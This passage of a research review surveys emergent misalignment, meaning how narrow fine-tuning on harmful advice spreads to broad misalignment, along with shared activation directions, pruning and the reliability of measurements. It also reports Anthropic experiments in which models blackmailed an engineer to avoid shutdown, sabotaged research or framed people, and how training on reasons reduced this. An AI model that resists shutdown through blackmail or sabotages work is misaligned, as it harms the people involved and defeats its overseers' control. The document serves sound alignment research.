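A narrow solution therefore exists, but ordinary training doesn't find it, and finding it took a strong penalty. With a smaller λ, some models gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers multiplied the weight changes by a constant. Those models had learned the general change, but it was too small to affect their answers before scaling. The comparisons that follow use models that did not become broadly misaligned when their weight changes were scaled up.

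### Efficiency and stability

Soligo and colleagues compared narrow and general solutions in three forms: a steering vector, a rank-1 LoRA adapter and a rank-32 LoRA adapter, each at layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

The researchers call a solution *efficient* if it reaches a low training loss with a small weight change. To measure efficiency, they multiplied each trained change by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The narrow solutions typically needed a larger change to reach their lowest loss, and even then their loss was higher than that of the general solutions.

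A *stable* solution is one that random changes to the weights harm less. If x is a trained vector or matrix, they replaced it with

x' = √(1 − ε²) x + εy,

where y is random noise orthogonal to x. If y has the same length as x, this turns x without changing its length. An ε of 0.1 keeps 99.5 percent of x and turns it by about 6 degrees. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solutions than for the general ones. The two measurements may not be independent, though. Noise scaled to the length of x is larger in absolute terms when x is longer, and the narrow solutions tended to be longer.

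The researchers also took models that had already learned the narrow solution, removed the KL penalty, and continued training them on the medical data. Both the steering vectors and the LoRA adapters drifted back to the general solution, and the models became broadly misaligned.

A toy model shows how efficiency could produce these results. Suppose the logit of a harmful answer is 3*a* + *b* on medical prompts and 3*a* on all others, and training has to raise the medical logit by 2. Changing only *b* would require a weight change of length 2 and leave other subjects unaffected. Gradient descent instead moves *a* three times as far as *b*, because the medical logit is three times as sensitive to *a*. It raises *a* by 0.6 and *b* by 0.2, a change of length 0.63, which also raises the logit on other subjects by 1.8. A penalty on changing the logit on other subjects would hold *a* at zero. If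 we then remove the penalty, further training again moves *a* three times as far as *b*, and the logit on other subjects rises nine-tenths as much as the medical logit.

The general solutions also had about twice the KL divergence from the chat model, on both medical and general questions. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore led to the solution that was closer to the original model in weights but further from it in outputs.

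The toy model doesn't explain why the general solutions had a lower loss even at their best size. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggested that a narrow solution has to recognise medical questions and sometimes fails to. Suppose a narrow model gives the target token a probability of 0.6 on 95 percent of medical questions and 0.001 on the rest, while a general model always gives it 0.5. The narrow model has a higher average probability, 0.57, but also a higher average loss, 0.83 compared with 0.69, because the logarithm makes the loss very large on the rare failures. A reader objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. The researchers had not yet tested the suggestion.

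These measurements also do not explain why a general change towards misalignment is so efficient. Soligo and colleagues suppose that the model forms a broad concept of misalignment in pretraining, but say they do not know why it does so.

### What a shared direction shows

Turner and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter can produce emergent misalignment. Such an adapter computes one number from its input, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the layer's output. A steering vector is simpler, since it adds the same vector whatever the input. Yet Soligo and colleagues trained narrow versions of both. A steering vector is the same for medical questions as for any others, so the model's later layers must respond to the vector differently on different subjects. The small size of an update therefore doesn't explain why its effects are broad.

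Different harmful datasets also change models in similar ways. Nadaf compared how fine-tuning had shifted the internal activations of three published versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on advice about extreme sports. The three shifts scored 0.90 on a similarity index, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites Fierro and Roger, who found shared directions in the weights as well.

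A shared direction could come from the harmful answers in all three datasets, from their similar style as short pieces of advice, or from a tendency of fine-tuning to use some directions whatever the data. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compared the main directions of three weight updates, produced by training on alignment data, harmful data and mathematics problems. Every pair overlapped more than chance would predict, but the harmful and mathematics updates overlapped most. Overlap alone is therefore weak evidence that a direction is related to harm.

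Nadaf tested the role of such directions by removing and adding them. He found them before any harmful fine-tuning by having the original model read identical answers after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. He then took the directions along which the activations differed most between the two prompts.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers (%) | Comparison |
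|---|---|---|
| Remove the directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0 | 27.5 when removing random directions |
| Remove the directions from the gradients of the weights | 26.6 | 26.7 without removing anything |
| Add the directions to the original model's activations | up to 45.4 | 0 when adding a random vector |

The last row shows that moving the original model along these directions is enough to make it misaligned. The first row is harder to interpret, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained on (its score on the narrow task fell from 0.90 to zero). Removing the directions may have stopped the model from representing a reckless speaker at all, leaving it nothing to generalise. When Nadaf removed them after fine-tuning instead, misalignment fell by only about a third.

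The second row is a warning about moving between activations and weights. Preventing the weights from writing along a direction did not prevent the behaviour, although the same directions in the activations clearly mattered. (The runs in that row trained fewer of the model's matrices, which is why they have their own comparison.)

Orgad and colleagues came closer to separating the broad change from the narrow one. They multiplied each weight by the gradient of the loss on misaligned answers, which estimates how much setting that weight to zero would change the loss. They then set to zero a small group of weights that supported those answers but mattered little for ordinary tasks, and afterwards fine-tuned the model on harmful advice. This reduced broad misalignment in every model and dataset they tried, and the models still learned the narrow task. Zeroing weights identified from one dataset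 often reduced misalignment from training on another, while zeroing random weights had no such effect.

Orgad and colleagues' pruning result is good evidence that the broad change depends partly on weights the narrow task doesn't need. It also fits the efficiency account, in which training finds the general solution when that is easy and can find another when it isn't. But they did not measure efficiency, so they can't say whether it explains why the pruning worked.

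### What the first training step predicts

As with subliminal learning, we can calculate before training whether the first step on insecure code would make misaligned answers to unrelated questions more likely. Nadaf did this by taking the dot product of the first Adam step's direction and the gradient of a *margin*, the log-probability of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned answer of similar length.

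The first step on insecure code raised the margin more than the first step on the same code with an educational framing. The difference had the expected sign in 69 percent of 75 groups of prompts, but was only about 7 percent of the effect that the two datasets had in common. And harmless data had the same kind of effect:

| Training data for the first step | Cosine similarity with the margin's gradient |
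|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless conversations | 0.0233 |
| Insecure code | 0.0192 |
| Insecure code with the link between prompts and answers destroyed | 0.0316 |
| A random direction | 0.000003 |

Someone who ranked the datasets by this measure would have picked harmless conversations as more dangerous than insecure code.

The same measure was much better at predicting which questions would be affected. Across groups of questions, its correlation with the actual change in the margin was 0.77 to 0.80, and the relation was about as steep after 375 steps as after 20. A first-order calculation therefore remained informative throughout a short training run, but it mostly predicted how easily each question's margin moves under any fine-tuning.

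The margin is also a poor measure of behaviour. In another experiment, Nadaf trained one model on bad answers and another on harmless answers, both across a mixture of four subjects. Training on bad answers raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128, and training on harmless answers raised it by 115. In sampled text, however, the model trained on bad answers gave misaligned answers 26.9 percent of the time, compared with 1.0 percent for the other model.

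### How far the measurements can be trusted

Nadaf could not reproduce the result of the educational control in sampled answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, while models trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time. Insecure code has only a weak effect in this model, so this finding doesn't refute the original result, but that result may not hold for every model.

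In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) built two datasets from online chemistry questions, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Fine-tuning on either one made the model broadly misaligned, though the downvoted answers had a stronger effect. If even good answers can do this, some of the misalignment that researchers measure after fine-tuning may come from the model forgetting its earlier safety training.

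They also tried to avoid the general solution by changing only the learning-rate schedule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with schedules that were smooth, had restarts, or repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. Then they searched for pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better score for alignment or harmlessness. On sets of 200 or more questions, the largest score advantage in such pairs was between 1.5 and 4.1 points out of 100. With only 24 questions it was as much as 19 points, so small tests can easily show an improvement that isn't there. This agrees with Soligo and colleagues, who needed an explicit penalty to reach the narrow solution. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, and all the runs used LoRA.

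In the same study, the model's activations before fine-tuning partly predicted how it would answer afterwards. A simple regression using only the activations on each test question explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation between questions in the later scores. Test questions with activations more like those of the training prompts also tended to shift in more similar ways, as we would expect from the last layer's share of the kernel. This relation was strong in the middle of the network, where a fitted curve explained 84 percent of the variation, but much weaker at the final layer, where it explained 26 percent.

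The measured rate of misalignment also depends on the test questions. Researchers disagree about whether mixing in harmless data prevents emergent misalignment, and *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) attributes much of this disagreement to the short prompts in the standard test. Lengthening the prompts substantially changed the measured misalignment in Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights. A mixture that seems to keep a model's misalignment narrow may therefore do so only for prompts of a certain length.

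### When good behaviour spreads

Developers would like good behaviour to spread as readily. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied scenarios in which a model acting on its own could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the original tests of this kind, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it took the harmful option.

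| Additional training data | Size (millions of tokens) | Harmful choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI does not take the harmful option | 30 | 15 |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 | 3 |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | 85 | 1 |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 | about 1 |

In the last dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, without using tools. Training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of misaligned behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like those in the test did not improve results on held-out audits.

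The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. In the last stage of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. A model trained on answers that had not been rewritten this way still made harmful choices 19 percent of the time. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than demonstrating the behaviour, and say they don't fully understand why.

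The one-step formula may partly explain this. In the first scenario dataset, the model generated the answers itself, and the researchers kept only the acceptable ones. The model already made acceptable choices 78 percent of the time, so its errors on these answers were small, and so were the training updates. For the second dataset, the researchers added instructions to the system prompt while the model wrote its answers, then removed the instructions before training. Without the instructions, those answers would have been less likely, so the errors were larger. This would explain why the second dataset changed the model more, but not why training on advice to users changed how the model itself acted.

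Good behaviour doesn't always spread this well. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in an *Interpretability team priorities update* from Anthropic that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had already seen signs of this. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 was more likely to sabotage research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such scenarios.

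### What a prediction would require

The same mechanism could explain why training on bad advice changes behaviour broadly while training on good conduct can fail to, without treating harm as special. In both cases, several changes to the weights fit the training data but have different effects on behaviour outside it. On the efficiency account, the result depends on which of these changes training can make most easily from the current weights. This remains a hypothesis for alignment training, since Soligo and colleagues measured efficiency only for harmful advice.

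What a model learns from fine-tuning depends on the starting model as well as the data. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about how the models should behave, then gave them identical alignment fine-tuning. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values. As with subliminal learning, inspecting the fine-tuning data alone could not have revealed the difference.

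Even with full access to the starting weights, a developer would have to know which alternatives to compare. Soligo and colleagues could measure the efficiency of the narrow solution only because they had already thought of it, written a penalty that produced it and trained a model with that penalty. For a new dataset, the developer would also need questions that reveal the general change, varied enough in form and length to show when it is merely suppressed. For now, the developer would also have to run the training and compare the solutions it reaches, because a comparison of first steps ranked harmless conversation above insecure code.
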